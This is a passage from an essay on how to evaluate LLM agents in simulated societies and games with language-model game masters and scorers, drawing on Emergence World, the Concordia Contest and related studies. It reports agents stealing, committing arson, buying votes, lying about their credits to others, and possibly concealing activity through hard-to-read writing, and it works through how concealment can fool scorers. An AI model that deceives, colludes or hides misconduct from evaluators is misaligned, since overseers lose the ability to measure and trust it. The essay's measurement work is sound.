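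Scorers can also mistake a note about an act for the act itself. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash classify all 70,489 logged actions. When an agent wrote in its memory that it had stolen credits, the classifier counted the note as another violation, and it also counted failed attempts. In the GPT-5-mini town, it flagged 23 violations of all kinds, although the agents had committed only two successful crimes. Counting notes as acts gives an agent that records its thefts a worse score than one that steals and writes nothing down. The researchers noticed the problem and counted crimes from the tool calls instead.

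### Agreements and promises that nobody stored

In the Grok town, two agents called Flora and Genome agreed to vote for each other's proposals, and both did. (The towns used the same ten characters, so these names also appear in towns run with different models.) No credits changed hands, so the deal did not appear in the credit ledger, and the voting record showed only two ordinary votes. The researchers found the deal by matching messages to votes.

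Colluders benefit when the record omits agreements between agents, because the evaluator then sees only the results of collusion. If two sellers fix a price, the record shows two similar prices, which honest competition could also produce. It is stronger evidence of collusion if their prices move together soon after a private conversation, and more closely than the prices of sellers who never talked. To detect this, the evaluator needs logs of private messages that include the time and recipients.

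A game master that fails to record promises can also let an agent break them unpunished. A tit-for-tat player can punish a breach only if it learns that one occurred. If the game master never stores Ben's promise, it may tell Ana only that the day passed quietly, and she will go on trusting him. In the ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a constant defector earns 14 points against tit-for-tat, but 50 if its partner never observes the defections and so keeps cooperating. When a promise is missing, the log contains a payment or favour that one agent gave in exchange for something, but nothing given in return.

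Emergence World shows how a scoring rule can make this worse. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. But across all five towns, the audit confirmed only two vote trades and no completed bribes. In some attempted bribes, the promised payment never arrived.

This is weaker evidence that little corruption took place than it seems, because the auditors confirmed that an agent had bought a vote with credits only if they found an offer, a vote and a payment. Suppose one agent promises 2 credits for a vote, gets the vote and pays, while another makes the same promise, gets the vote and keeps the credits. The auditors would list the first agent as a buyer of votes and list nothing against the second, even though it corrupted the vote and cheated its accomplice. The published totals don't show how many offers ended this way.

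### Deals that nobody made

A game master can also remove conflict from the record by inventing a compromise, as it did in the market scene when it had Ben accept 6 coins without his agent's consent. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

Suppose a crate of fish is worth 9 coins to Ana, and Ben won't sell for less than 5. If Ana offers 7, Ben accepts and she gains 2. If she refuses to go above 4, there is no sale and she gains nothing. But if the game master resolves the deadlock by splitting the difference between her 4 and Ben's asking price of 8, Ana gets the crate for 6 and gains 3, so she does better by refusing to bargain than by making a reasonable offer. The evaluator sees a completed sale and may conclude that she is a good negotiator. Evaluators can look for this problem by checking the log for agreements that one of the parties never stated they accepted.

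Invented deals could also affect checks that seem independent of the score. In the Concordia Contest, Smith and colleagues had a language model read the logged dialogue and rate agents from 1 to 5 on traits such as fairness and empathy. Agents with better ratings tended to earn higher returns, which Smith and colleagues take as a sign that cooperative behaviour went with strong performance. They may well be right, but invented compromises could also contribute to this pattern, because a compromise raises an agent's return and can make the rest of the conversation friendlier once the agents believe they have a deal. An evaluator could test for this by rating only what each agent said before the game master's first ruling.

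### Leaks, turn order and default moves

Private information leaks when the text used to produce Ben's observation includes something that only Ana should know. If Ben learns that Ana could pay up to 9 coins, he will ask for 9, which will make her look bad at bluffing and him look good at reading people. The leak shows up in the record when an agent mentions or acts on a fact that no earlier message or observation gave it.

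Agents can also give secrets away themselves. Shapira's *Agents of Chaos* describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers studied AI agents that had real email accounts and chat access. The failures they documented included disclosure of sensitive information. The test had no game master, so it provides only indirect evidence about simulations that use one. An evaluator who finds a leak in a simulation still has to determine whether the agent or the game master caused it, because only the agent's mistakes should affect its score.

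Some information is public by design. In Emergence World, every agent's prompt lists the other residents' locations and rough credit brackets. The tool for stealing also warns that the victim and anyone nearby will know who did it. A low number of thefts might therefore partly reflect the certainty of being caught.

Turn order can decide who wins when two attempts conflict and the program passes them to a language model one at a time. If Ana and Carla both try to buy Ben's last crate, and the program always handles Ana first, she wins every time. An agent that immediately takes what it wants will also do better than one that first asks what the others need. Evaluators can detect this fault by checking the logs to see whether winning depends on an agent's position in the turn order.

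The order in which agents vote can also affect the recorded result. The agents in the Claude town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and Akkil and colleagues describe such high approval as rubber-stamping. But a proposal needed seven supporters out of ten, including the proposer, and passed automatically once six others had voted for it. Proposals received 5.7 votes on average. If voting closed when a proposal passed, later opponents could not vote, and a proposal with seven supporters and three opponents could have been recorded as six votes to none. The agents may really have agreed on almost everything, but the approval rate is not enough to show that they did.

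When a program can't interpret what an agent wrote, the game master has to assign a default move, which can reward the agent for a choice it didn't make. Smith and colleagues report that the language model in the contest sometimes failed to produce meaningful output. In the one-day strike described earlier, "goes to work as usual" would be a natural default. If at least three colleagues strike, a worker who goes to work earns 6 coins and a striker earns 4, so an agent that wrote gibberish would outscore one that joined the strike. If the default were to strike, an agent that wrote gibberish would appear to have cooperated with its colleagues.

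Emergence World used a classifier to check its log for violations in batches of 50 actions. When a request failed, the software marked the whole batch as free of violations. This happened to four batches in the Claude run, four in the Grok run and one in the Gemini run. These batches held at most 450 of the 70,489 actions, so the effect on the totals was probably small. It could be much larger in a test where failures are common, particularly if agents that write long or strange messages cause more of them. An evaluator can detect this by counting how many of each agent's actions were marked as free of violations because a request failed.

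### When errors blur a ranking and when they reverse it

Take two agents with 1,000 opportunities each to defect. Agent A defects in 10% of them and agent B in 30%. The record has a sensitivity of 0.6, meaning that it captures 60% of real defections. Its specificity is 0.95, so it wrongly lists 5% of all other actions as defections. If *p* is an agent's true rate of defection, the recorded rate is

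*r* = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity).

The last column of the table shows what happens if B conceals its defections so well that sensitivity for B falls to 0.2:

| | A | B | B, concealing well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defections | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Real defections in the record | 60 | 180 | 60 |
| False entries | 45 | 35 | 35 |
| Total in the record | 105 | 215 | 95 |
| Recorded rate | 10.5% | 21.5% | 9.5% |

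When the record has the same error rates for both agents, it shows a gap of 11 percentage points instead of the true 20, but B still looks worse. The recorded gap is the true gap multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.55 here. As long as that number is positive, the agents can appear in the wrong order only by chance.

With this kind of error, the evaluator needs more data. With 50 opportunities per agent, the true rates are about 2.6 standard errors apart, which would be fairly convincing. The recorded rates are only 1.5 standard errors apart, and the evaluator would need about 145 opportunities per agent to get back to 2.6.

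When B conceals well, however, its recorded rate is lower than A's, even though it defects three times as often. This reversal occurs whenever sensitivity for B is below about 23% and the other numbers stay the same. More data makes the wrong ranking look more reliable. With 1,000 opportunities each, B's false advantage is less than one standard error, so a careful evaluator would call it a tie. With 10,000 each, it is about 2.4 standard errors, which passes the usual test of statistical significance.

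False entries can also reverse a ranking. If specificity for A falls to 0.8 and B's errors stay at their original level, A's recorded rate rises to 24%, above B's 21.5%. An agent that seldom defects is especially vulnerable because nearly all its actions are innocent, and each could be wrongly recorded as a defection.

An agent that reports others could be wrongly flagged for lying. In Emergence World, an agent complained that another agent, Anvil, had stolen 5 credits and committed arson. The classifier flagged the complaint as a fabrication, although the ledger and the tool log confirmed both claims. The agent would have avoided this flag by keeping quiet about Anvil.

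The researchers checked every flag for deception against the credit ledger and the other logs:

| Town | Confirmed | Rejected | Impossible to check | All flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 18 | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Mixed | 12 | 7 | 9 | 28 |
| Gemini | 5 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Grok | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

They set aside the other 11 Claude flags, which came from declared experiments in which agents spread false claims to see how others would react.

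The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed deception. Typically, an agent told several others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, while the ledger showed that it had credits to spend. A count of crimes doesn't include this conduct. The Claude agents may not have been the most deceptive, though, because lies about money are the easiest to check. Half of the Gemini flags were for stories that the researchers had no data to check. These included claims such as "I rewrote the ledger", which must be false because no tool lets an agent do that. There is a good case for counting such claims as confirmed deception.

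Repetition also raised the Claude count. A claim sent to five other agents counted five times, and the researchers estimate that the 29 flags came from about six episodes. An agent that told one elaborate lie to a public meeting would get a single flag.

Writing style can also affect sensitivity. The classifier saw at most 300 characters of detail for each action, so it would miss a lie near the end of a long message. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports that in a second version of the experiment, released in September 2026, the agents developed ways of writing that human observers struggled to understand. It also reports the company's claim that the agents tried to conceal their activities. The Bulgarian news site Actualno reports that the Claude, GPT and Gemini agents were the hardest to follow, and the Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral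 agents the easiest. Shorthand needn't be a sign of concealment, since people who work together also abbreviate. Whatever the reason, a scorer will catch a larger share of the misconduct by agents whose writing it understands better. An evaluator can correct the recorded rates for these errors, but must measure the errors separately for each agent.

### Two crimes in a town that died out

Counts need a denominator even when every entry in the record is correct. *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary, lists 683 crimes in the Gemini town, 352 in the mixed town, 183 in the Grok town, 2 in the GPT-5-mini town and none in the Claude town. All ten Claude agents survived to the end, but the GPT-5-mini agents failed to take the actions they needed to survive, and all died within seven days. Their low count therefore doesn't show that they were almost as law-abiding as the Claude agents.

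These crime totals include only successful punches, thefts and acts of arson. Intimidation doesn't count, although Akkil and colleagues list it among the tools an agent could use to commit a violation. Lying doesn't count either. They say in one place that the rules prohibited deception but elsewhere that it broke no explicit rule, and the five founding articles of the town's constitution don't mention it.

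The prompt also gave agents a reason to commit some of these crimes. Each agent had to maintain its "influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others as ways to raise it, but also described physical violence as criminal. The totals therefore measure how agents responded to this incentive, which is reasonable to test but differs from spontaneous aggression.

The figures don't fully agree. Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent gives 237 violations for the mixed town, compared with 352 in the company's summary. The same breakdown lists 28 acts of arson by an agent called Flora, while a description of her campaign gives 56. ThePrint reports 204 crimes for the Grok town instead of 183. The breakdown also lists three violations for a Claude agent called Kade, whose log contains two thefts and one act of intimidation, so at least this count used a wider definition. Kade stole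 from Flora after she had burned down his home twice, and the count doesn't distinguish this from an unprovoked theft.

A simple correction is to divide the crimes by the number of days that agents lived, adding up all ten. Akkil and colleagues also publish violations as a share of all actions:

| Town | Crimes | Agent-days lived | Crimes per agent-day | Violations per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
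| Gemini | 683 | 150 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Grok | 183 | About 40 at most | At least 4.6 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 70 at most | At least 0.03 | 0.4 |
| Claude | 0 | 150 | 0 | 0 |

The Gemini town had almost four times as many crimes as the Grok town, but about the same number per agent-day. The Grok town's total was lower mainly because its agents died so early. Euronews (2026) said the researchers measured a "crime rate", but the numbers it reported were totals.

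GPT-5-mini's rate is still low after this correction, but it is hard to interpret. The Grok town had about 92 times as many crimes as the GPT-5-mini town, but only about 12 times as many violations per action. Two crimes at a rate of 0.4% would imply about 500 actions, or roughly seven per agent per day. For comparison, Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town, or about 120 a day. Either the GPT-5-mini agents took very few actions, or the published rate includes more than the two successful crimes. Two crimes are also too few to estimate a rate precisely, because that count is compatible with an average of anywhere from about 0.2 to 7 crimes per run over many runs of the same town.

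Theft rates per day or per action don't account for how many opportunities an agent had to steal. To steal, an agent has to stand next to another agent that has credits. At least three agents visited 94% of the buildings in the Gemini town but only 24% in the GPT-5-mini town. The GPT-5-mini agents may have had few chances to steal, or they may have had many and let them pass, which would be much better evidence of restraint. An agent can also lower its rate per action by doing more of anything else. If it steals 5 times in 100 actions, its rate is 5%, but if it also writes 400 diary entries, the rate falls to 1%.

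The evaluator should therefore define what counts as an opportunity for each kind of conduct and have the environment log each one. An opportunity for theft could be a turn on which the agent is next to someone with credits. An opportunity to break a promise is a promise that falls due, and an opportunity to lie about money is a conversation in which the agent states its balance. Without this log, a count of thefts is as hard to interpret as the count of broken agreements in Vending-Bench Arena.

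Agents also influence how many opportunities for misconduct they get. An agent deserves some credit for staying at home to avoid temptation and blame for seeking out victims, so the number of opportunities is worth reporting as well as the rate. Survival is just as important to report, because an agent that does nothing will break no rules and make no false promises, and will top any table that counts only misconduct.

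The same correction narrows the gap in deception. The 18 confirmed lies in the Claude town come to 0.12 per agent-day, and the 4 in the Grok town come to at least 0.10, so it would be wrong to call the Claude agents much more dishonest than the Grok agents. The headline *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) is also too simple, because it doesn't say that "safest" refers to crimes. Akkil and colleagues say that their results don't support a ranking of the models.

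### Building a record that others can check

Most of these faults are easier to prevent or detect if the software keeps public and private records separate. The public record should contain only what every agent could observe. Each agent also needs a private record of its own messages, observations and holdings. The game master should write an agent's observations using only the public record and that agent's private record, while the scorer can read all the records. A secret agreement then appears in the private records of the agents that made it, so the evaluator can find it without revealing it to the other agents.

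The record needs to attribute each claim to whoever made it. "Ana said that she paid Ben yesterday" is a safe entry because it remains true even if she lied. The software can store the payment in a separate field that changes only when coins move. Status labels like "implemented" also need to change only when the action has happened. In the case of Lux, a short program could have checked the list of residents before the town hall marked the proposal as done.

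Each commitment entry should store who promised what, to whom and by when, as advised earlier. The vote-buying cases show that it should also track what each side has done. If one agent offers another 2 credits for a vote, the entry can show that the first agent made the offer, the second delivered the vote and no payment followed. The evaluator can then count attempted corruption and broken promises separately.

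Evaluators should be able to recompute payoffs from raw actions, meaning the agents' exact words and the operations that followed, before any summary by the game master. After each episode, a separate program can apply the payoff formula to these actions and compare the results with the reported scores. In the earlier example, two tit-for-tat players finished with 29 and 24 points because the game master misread a cooperative move in round four. Recomputing the payoffs gives them 27 each.

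Recomputing the scores doesn't restore the 30 points each agent would have earned without the mistake, because the retaliation that followed really happened. To find out how the agents would have played, the evaluator has to correct round four and run the episode again from there. Recomputing is useful for finding errors, but it can't fully repair an episode in which the agents have already reacted to one.

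Evaluators should keep unreadable actions marked as unreadable in the record. Suppose an agent has 50 opportunities to defect, and it defects in 10, cooperates in 32 and gives an unreadable response in 8. Counting the unreadable responses as cooperation gives a defection rate of 20%, and counting them as defection gives 36%. Reporting both rates is more honest than reporting only the one produced by a default setting. If two agents' ranges overlap, the evaluator should fix the cause of the unreadable responses before ranking the agents.

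The program should collect all conflicting attempts before it resolves any of them, then apply a tie-break rule that the evaluator wrote in advance. A random draw is fair on average, and storing its result lets others reproduce the episode. Voting should stay open until every agent has had a chance to vote, even if the outcome is already certain, because the remaining votes still provide information about the agents.

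Emergence AI's audit shows that a reliable ledger can help separate real deception from false alarms. Of the classifier's 81 flags for deception, the researchers confirmed 39, rejected 14, set aside 11 and couldn't check 17. Without the ledger and the other logs, all 81 would have looked equally valid. But the audit covered only statements that the classifier had flagged. The researchers' one check for missed cases looked at punches, thefts and arson, which the tool log already listed, so nobody knows how many lies the classifier missed.

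## Testing the game master with scripted players and repeated runs

Emergence AI's researchers found most of their recording faults only after the towns had run. An evaluator can find many of these faults beforehand by giving the game master actions whose correct results are known. The evaluator should start with clear moves, because a game master that can't calculate the result of a simple sale will fail every later test, and those failures will be hard to interpret.

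### Scripted players with known payoffs

A scripted player follows a fixed rule, so the evaluator can work out its correct payoff in advance. In ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat should earn 9 points against a constant defector, and the defector should earn 14. If the game master mistakes the first defection for cooperation, it awards each player 3 points, and the misinformed tit-for-tat player cooperates again in round two and gets nothing. The final scores are then 11 and 16. The defector still leads by 5 points, so a ranking would look normal, but comparing the scores with the expected payoffs round by round reveals the error in the first round.

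Because the game master takes sentences as input, the evaluator has to write each move in several ways, from plain ("I send all the nets I promised") to indirect ("Every last net is on the cart"). If the game master makes no mistakes in about 300 moves, the evaluator can be reasonably confident that its error rate is below 1%. At 1% per move, about 18% of ten-round games between two players would still contain an error.

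Writing a script for each likely fault also helps. A seller who never accepts an offer should end every episode with all his stock, so any recorded sale is a game master error. A buyer who claims to have paid but never pays should still owe the money.

The test should include actions that fail, actions that change nothing and actions that change several values. Liu and colleagues sorted their 400 test cases in this way. DeepSeek-V3.2 made no mistakes when the state stayed the same, but it got the new state right in only 22% of cases where one or two values had to change. It would have scored nearly full marks on a test made up mostly of refused payments. Comparing stored values is also safer than comparing messages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the expected messages for failed actions because it left out the surrounding format, yet it handled the state correctly in all of those cases.

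Tit-for-tat and constant defection cover few of the situations in real play. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, had three language models write 9,216 strategies for group games, first in words and then as code. Strategies like these would make more varied scripted players, and an evaluator can still calculate what each should earn from its moves. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy 30 times against each of the 5,461 possible opponent histories in a four-player game of seven rounds. That many runs would be too expensive with a game master that calls a language model for every action, so an evaluator has to choose a sample of histories that includes rare ones, such as a betrayal after long cooperation.

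Their games also have known limits on what a group can earn. In the Public Goods Game, each player either keeps 1 unit or contributes it, and the game doubles the contributions and divides them equally. Four players together earn 8 units a round if everyone contributes and 4 if nobody does, so a recorded total above 160 or below 80 over 20 rounds must be wrong. Checking the limits catches only large errors, but it works in every episode, including those where language models choose the moves.

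### Replaying one list of actions

A game master that handles clear moves correctly may still rule differently on a vague one from run to run. To measure this, the evaluator replays the same actions from one episode through the game master many times and counts how often the outcome changes. No player agent runs during the replay, so all the variation comes from the game master.

Suppose Ben's "We'll see about the sixth" leads to a sale of six apples in 14 of 20 replays and no sale in the other 6. Ana then gets 18 points in some runs and 10 in others for the same words, and two replays picked at random have different outcomes 44% of the time.

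The evaluator can restart each action from the same stored state to see which rulings are unstable, or let changes carry forward to see how far the effects of one altered ruling spread. Carrying changes forward works only for a while, because later actions on the list may stop making sense. For example, Ana can't resell apples if an altered ruling meant she never received them.

Some variation is intentional. If the designer gave theft a 30% chance of success, 200 replays should produce about 60 successes, and a count below 47 or above 73 would be suspicious. A ruling that never varies can still be wrong. For example, setting the model's temperature (the amount of randomness in its output) to zero may make it misread Ben's remark the same way every time.

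The number of runs should depend on how precise the result needs to be. Clerc and colleagues added live sessions until the running average of each score moved by less than 0.005 from one session to the next, which took about 100 sessions per manager. This rule doesn't ensure a precise average, because a single new session can hardly move an average of 100. The open manager's robustness scores had a standard deviation of 0.40, so their average has a standard error of 0.40/√100 = 0.04, eight times the threshold. It would be better to stop when the standard error is small enough.

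### Changing what should not matter

The evaluator can then change features that should make no difference and see whether the payoffs move:

- Swap the names "Ana" and "Ben" throughout a stored episode. The payoffs should follow the roles.
- Reverse the order in which the game master receives simultaneous choices. This test doesn't apply if one player is supposed to see the other's move first.
- Replace each action with a paraphrase.
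- Stretch a ten-word offer to a hundred words without adding a reason or a promise, since a good reason could legitimately persuade someone.

Comparing the two versions of each episode directly works best, because the variation they share cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) sets out the statistics for such paired comparisons. Suppose payoffs vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 8, but the difference between the long and short versions of the same episode has a standard deviation of only 5. With 50 pairs, an average gain of 2 points for long speeches is 2.8 standard errors from zero. If the evaluator compared 50 long episodes with 50 unrelated short ones, the same gain would be only 1.25 standard errors from zero and could easily be chance.

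Player agents can be sensitive to presentation too. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing only the format of the text describing the agent's character reduced cooperation by GPT-5.2 from 98.2% to 23.0%. The largest difference between formats was 77.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

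Ordinary rules determined the payoffs in that experiment, so it provides no direct evidence about game masters. It does suggest that a game master could influence players through the format of its observations. However, observations resemble the record of past rounds that the agents received more than they resemble the character description, which is part of an agent's instructions. Changing the record's format had much less effect. The largest difference was 13.8 points, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only GPT-5.2's difference, 6.2 points, was statistically significant.

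Testing agents only against scripted players can understate how much the character format affects their cooperation. Changing the format shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four scripted opponents, but by 75 points when two copies played each other. The effect was also larger when copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash played each other, but smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2. Evaluators should therefore repeat these tests with live agents.

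### Exchanging the model behind the game master

The last test replaces the language model that runs the game master. The evaluator first replays stored actions through both models and compares their rulings one by one, which takes less compute than running new episodes. A person can then read the disagreements to find ambiguous actions or unclear rules. The evaluator then runs live episodes to see whether the agents' payoffs or ranking change.

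Different models will probably disagree when used as game master. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score the same texts, and on average only 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between the texts. Those models were scoring texts, not running a game. Some of the disagreement may also be harmless, because a model that always scores 2 points lower than another still ranks the texts in the same order.

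If the game master and a player agent use the same model, that agent may gain an advantage. The game master may favour text that resembles its own, or it may understand such text better and misread fewer of that agent's moves. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible case of favouritism among scorers. Five models rated one another's answers as well as their own, and Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first place in its own ratings but came last in the five judges' combined ratings. But Qwen rated all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 out of 10, so it may have been unable to tell them apart.

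To test for such an advantage, the evaluator can cross the models. In this invented example, the numbers are average payoffs:

| | Game master runs on model A | Game master runs on model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs on model A | 24 | 21 |
| Agent runs on model B | 20 | 21 |

Agent A's lead of 4 points disappears when the game master changes. Either A's game master favours A, or B's game master favours B and hides a real difference. A game master running on a third model can help show which explanation is right. The managers that Clerc and colleagues tested shared a model with the player, so they might have accepted fewer commands from a player running on a different model. In the Concordia Contest, Gemma 2 probably ran the game master as well as the agents, but no entrant had a special advantage because they all used Gemma 2.

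### Checking the game before interpreting the players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) combines these checks in a study of AI development races. Language models played companies that choose in each round between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice adds 1 unit of progress and an unsafe one adds 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more points in the round itself. With two players, it earns 2.4 points against a safe opponent, who gets 0.6. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round.

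The company with the most progress wins 100 points but risks losing everything. Its risk is the share of its choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk the researchers set for each race (10%, 60% or 90%). Code calculates all of this. No player sees another's choice before making its own.

Pham and colleagues distinguish mechanical validity from task validity, which evaluators often conflate. Mechanical validity means that the engine applies the stated rules correctly. Task validity means that an agent can recall the rules, reconstruct the current state, apply a change to it and calculate the result. The researchers check both before asking whether agents' choices stay the same under equivalent descriptions of the game and how those choices compare with human play.

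Scripted players suit the mechanical check. If one company always chooses unsafe development and the other always chooses safe development for nine rounds, the first should have 9 × 2.4 + 100 = 121.6 points before the risk applies, and the second should have 9 × 0.6 = 5.4. With a maximum risk of 90%, the first should lose everything in about 900 of 1,000 races. Pham and colleagues say they verified the engine but publish no separate results. This is a small gap for a coded engine, but it would be serious if a language model decided the outcomes.

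For task validity, they collected 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, to 41 questions about the game:

| What the question required | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Looking up the payoff for one round | 100.0% |
| Recalling a rule | 97.4% |
| Calculating the final score | 53.3% |
| Reconstructing the current state | 37.0% |
| Working out the next state | 22.2% |
| Calculating an expected payoff | 16.7% |

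If the evaluator had asked only about the rules, the model would have seemed to understand the game. When an agent this confused makes a poor move, nobody can tell whether it had a bad strategy or had lost track of the race. An evaluator could ask a language-model game master the same questions, since it needs the same abilities.

Pham and colleagues then gave the agents a card that listed the payoff, progress and risk for each possible combination of moves in the current round but added no new rules. The rate of unsafe choices rose from 52.0% to 60.8%, though the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the increase is unclear. Only 3.3% of first-round choices changed, and most of the differences appeared later.

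In another experiment, the researchers presented the same game through different stories and replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The rate of unsafe choices differed by up to 34.0 percentage points from that in a plain, abstract version. Paired races began with the same choices and then diverged, so testing only the opening round would have missed the effect. When the researchers asked for single choices from stored states, the largest difference was 16.7 points. When Q rather than P stood for "safe", all the differences were zero.

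The researchers acknowledge two weaknesses in this result. The meaning of the letters alternated with the repetition number, so the design doesn't fully separate the two. The model also failed the accompanying comprehension test, with only 12.5% of its state updates correct. The experiment therefore shows that an equivalent presentation changed later actions, but not that an agent that understood the game would have reacted the same way.

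The published comprehension audit covers only Qwen, but most of the paper's behavioural results concern seven other models, including Claude Opus 5. The results for those models are therefore harder to interpret than the paper's audit-first approach suggests. The Claude Opus 5 result also shows why scripted opponents are useful. The model almost always chose unsafe development when the risk was low and safe development when the risk was high. Because its opponent was a copy doing the same, it seemed to respond strongly to the opponent's previous move. A scripted opponent that ignored the risk would have shown that the model was responding to the risk instead.

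### Dividing up the variation in scores

After these tests, some variation will remain, and the evaluator needs to know where it comes from. Suppose several agents play the same scenarios several times, and the scores vary for three reasons:

- Some agents are better than others on average. This variance is 4.
- Each agent does unusually well in some scenarios and badly in others, even after allowing for how hard each scenario is. This variance is 6.
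- The same agent gets different scores when it repeats the same scenario. This variance is 10.

A scenario's general difficulty does not affect the comparison because every agent faces it. The evaluator wants to measure the first source, so the other two count as error.

Let *s* be the number of scenarios and *r* the number of runs in each. Averaging *r* runs reduces the run variance within one scenario to 10/*r*, but it leaves the 6 untouched, because every run takes place in the same scenario. An agent's average in one scenario therefore has an error variance of 6 + 10/*r*. Averaging over *s* independent scenarios divides all of this by *s*:

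error variance = 6/*s* + 10/(*s* · *r*).

An evaluator who can afford 70 episodes per agent could divide them in several ways. The last column shows how far apart two agents' scores must be to rule out chance at the usual 95% level, which is 1.96 × √(2 × error variance), a formula that *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) applies to benchmarks:

| Scenarios × runs | Error variance | Smallest clear difference |
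|---|---|---|
| 1 × 70 | 6/1 + 10/70 = 6.14 | 6.9 points |
| 14 × 5 | 6/14 + 10/70 = 0.57 | 2.1 points |
| 70 × 1 | 6/70 + 10/70 = 0.23 | 1.3 points |

With a variance of 4, agents typically differ from the average by about 2 points, so the error in 70 runs of a single scenario would hide most of the real differences. More runs of the same scenario wouldn't help, since even a million would leave an error variance of 6.

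The last design looks best, but *Ask Which, Not How Good* points out that with only one run per scenario, the evaluator can't separate run noise from an agent's particular strengths in that scenario. The paper uses three runs per scenario, which gives an error variance of 0.41 with 23 scenarios.

An evaluator has to estimate the variances of 4, 6 and 10 from data. The spread between repeated runs gives the 10 directly. With five runs per scenario, an agent's scenario averages will have a variance of about 8 after the evaluator removes the effects of agent and scenario. Run noise accounts for 10/5 = 2 of that, which leaves 6. The agent variance of 4 is harder to estimate, because a comparison of five agents provides only five averages.

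The 10 includes randomness from the player agents as well as the game master. The replay test gives a rough estimate of the game master's share, but the two sources can't simply be added in live play, where one changed ruling can alter everything that follows. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 for repeated runs of the same task in a code benchmark, so extra runs often added little. A long episode with dozens of rulings may well vary more between runs.

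The formula also assumes that the scenarios are independent, but the contest's 14 held-out scenarios came from five substrates. If agents' strengths depended entirely on the substrate, the contest would in effect have had five scenarios, and the error variance in this example would be at least about 1.3 instead of 0.57.

Above all, the formula leaves out any error from using one game master model throughout. Suppose the choice of model changes agents' relative scores, with a variance of 2. With 14 scenarios and five runs, the total error variance is 0.57 + 2 = 2.57, and adding scenarios or runs can't bring it below 2. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends reporting results under different models alongside the main score, because repeating the same design can't reduce such effects.

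Another option is to rotate the models. Zhu and colleagues did this with scorers, using five ratings per question. When one judge gave all five ratings, the top-ranked model differed from the full panel's in 51% of trials. When the ratings rotated among five judges, this fell to 20%. An evaluator could run each of a scenario's five episodes with a different game master model. In the example, this would reduce the total error variance to 0.57 + 2/5 = 0.97, but it wouldn't remove a bias that all the models share.

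### What passing leaves open, and what to publish

A game master can pass all these tests and still run a poor evaluation. It may correctly apply rules under which constant defection wins. It may also misjudge a tactic that no script contains, such as Ana's claim to be a tax inspector. Several models trained on similar text may misjudge that tactic in the same way. Evaluators should read a sample of rulings from live episodes, especially those that changed payoffs the most.

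Others can repeat the tests only if the evaluator publishes enough detail. Pham and colleagues saved every prompt, response, retry, state change, configuration and random seed. For a simulation with a language-model game master, I would publish at least:

- the exact version, access dates and settings of every model, including the game master's
- the software version and any local changes to it
- every prompt as the model received it, including text that code added during the episode
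- each raw response, the action that the software read from it, and any failed or repeated calls
- the state before and after every action
- the random seeds and the order in which the program handled actions
- the scripted players, their sentences and their expected payoffs
- the rules for excluding episodes, and how many episodes they removed.

Exclusion rules matter because one unreadable response can affect everything after it. Pham and colleagues treat a whole race as contaminated if the software had to substitute a default action even once. This is sensible, but an agent that often needs substitutions may then be scored only on its best races, so the number of excluded races should be reported with its score.

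The amount of testing needed depends on the claim. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ask for modest checks when a simulation only suggests hypotheses, stronger ones when it supports a causal claim, and the strongest when it informs policy. Both this paper and their later one on the butterfly effect include a reporting card. In the later version, researchers use the card to state their claim and list the changes they will test before reporting the results. Its accompanying checklist covers 13 aspects of a simulation, from prompt format to population size, but has no separate entry for a game master. An evaluator who uses a game master should go through the list once for the text the players read and again for the text the game master reads.

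## Testing the scorer against planted conduct and human judges

The final scores can be wrong even if the game master rules correctly on every sale and promise, because the scorer can misread the record. To test the scorer separately, the evaluator gives it stored episodes in which the agents' conduct is already known. No game master runs during this test, so any error comes from the scorer.

### Code, language models and people as scorers

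In the market scene, Ana told Ben that a stall across the square charges only 5 coins. A coded rule can check this claim against the stored list of stalls and gives the same answer every time. But the rule works only if the claim is recorded as a separate entry, so it misses a hint such as "You know what they charge over there". A language model can interpret the hint, but Ana's tone or the way the episode ended may influence its verdict. Human raters can interpret hints too, but they are slow and expensive and often disagree.

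Scoring fairness involves a similar trade-off. Code can measure the difference between two payoffs exactly, but it ignores whether one side accepted less in return for a favour. A language model or a person can take the favour into account, but may mistake politeness for fairness. Trait ratings from a language model, like those Smith and colleagues collected in the Concordia Contest, could contain this mistake.

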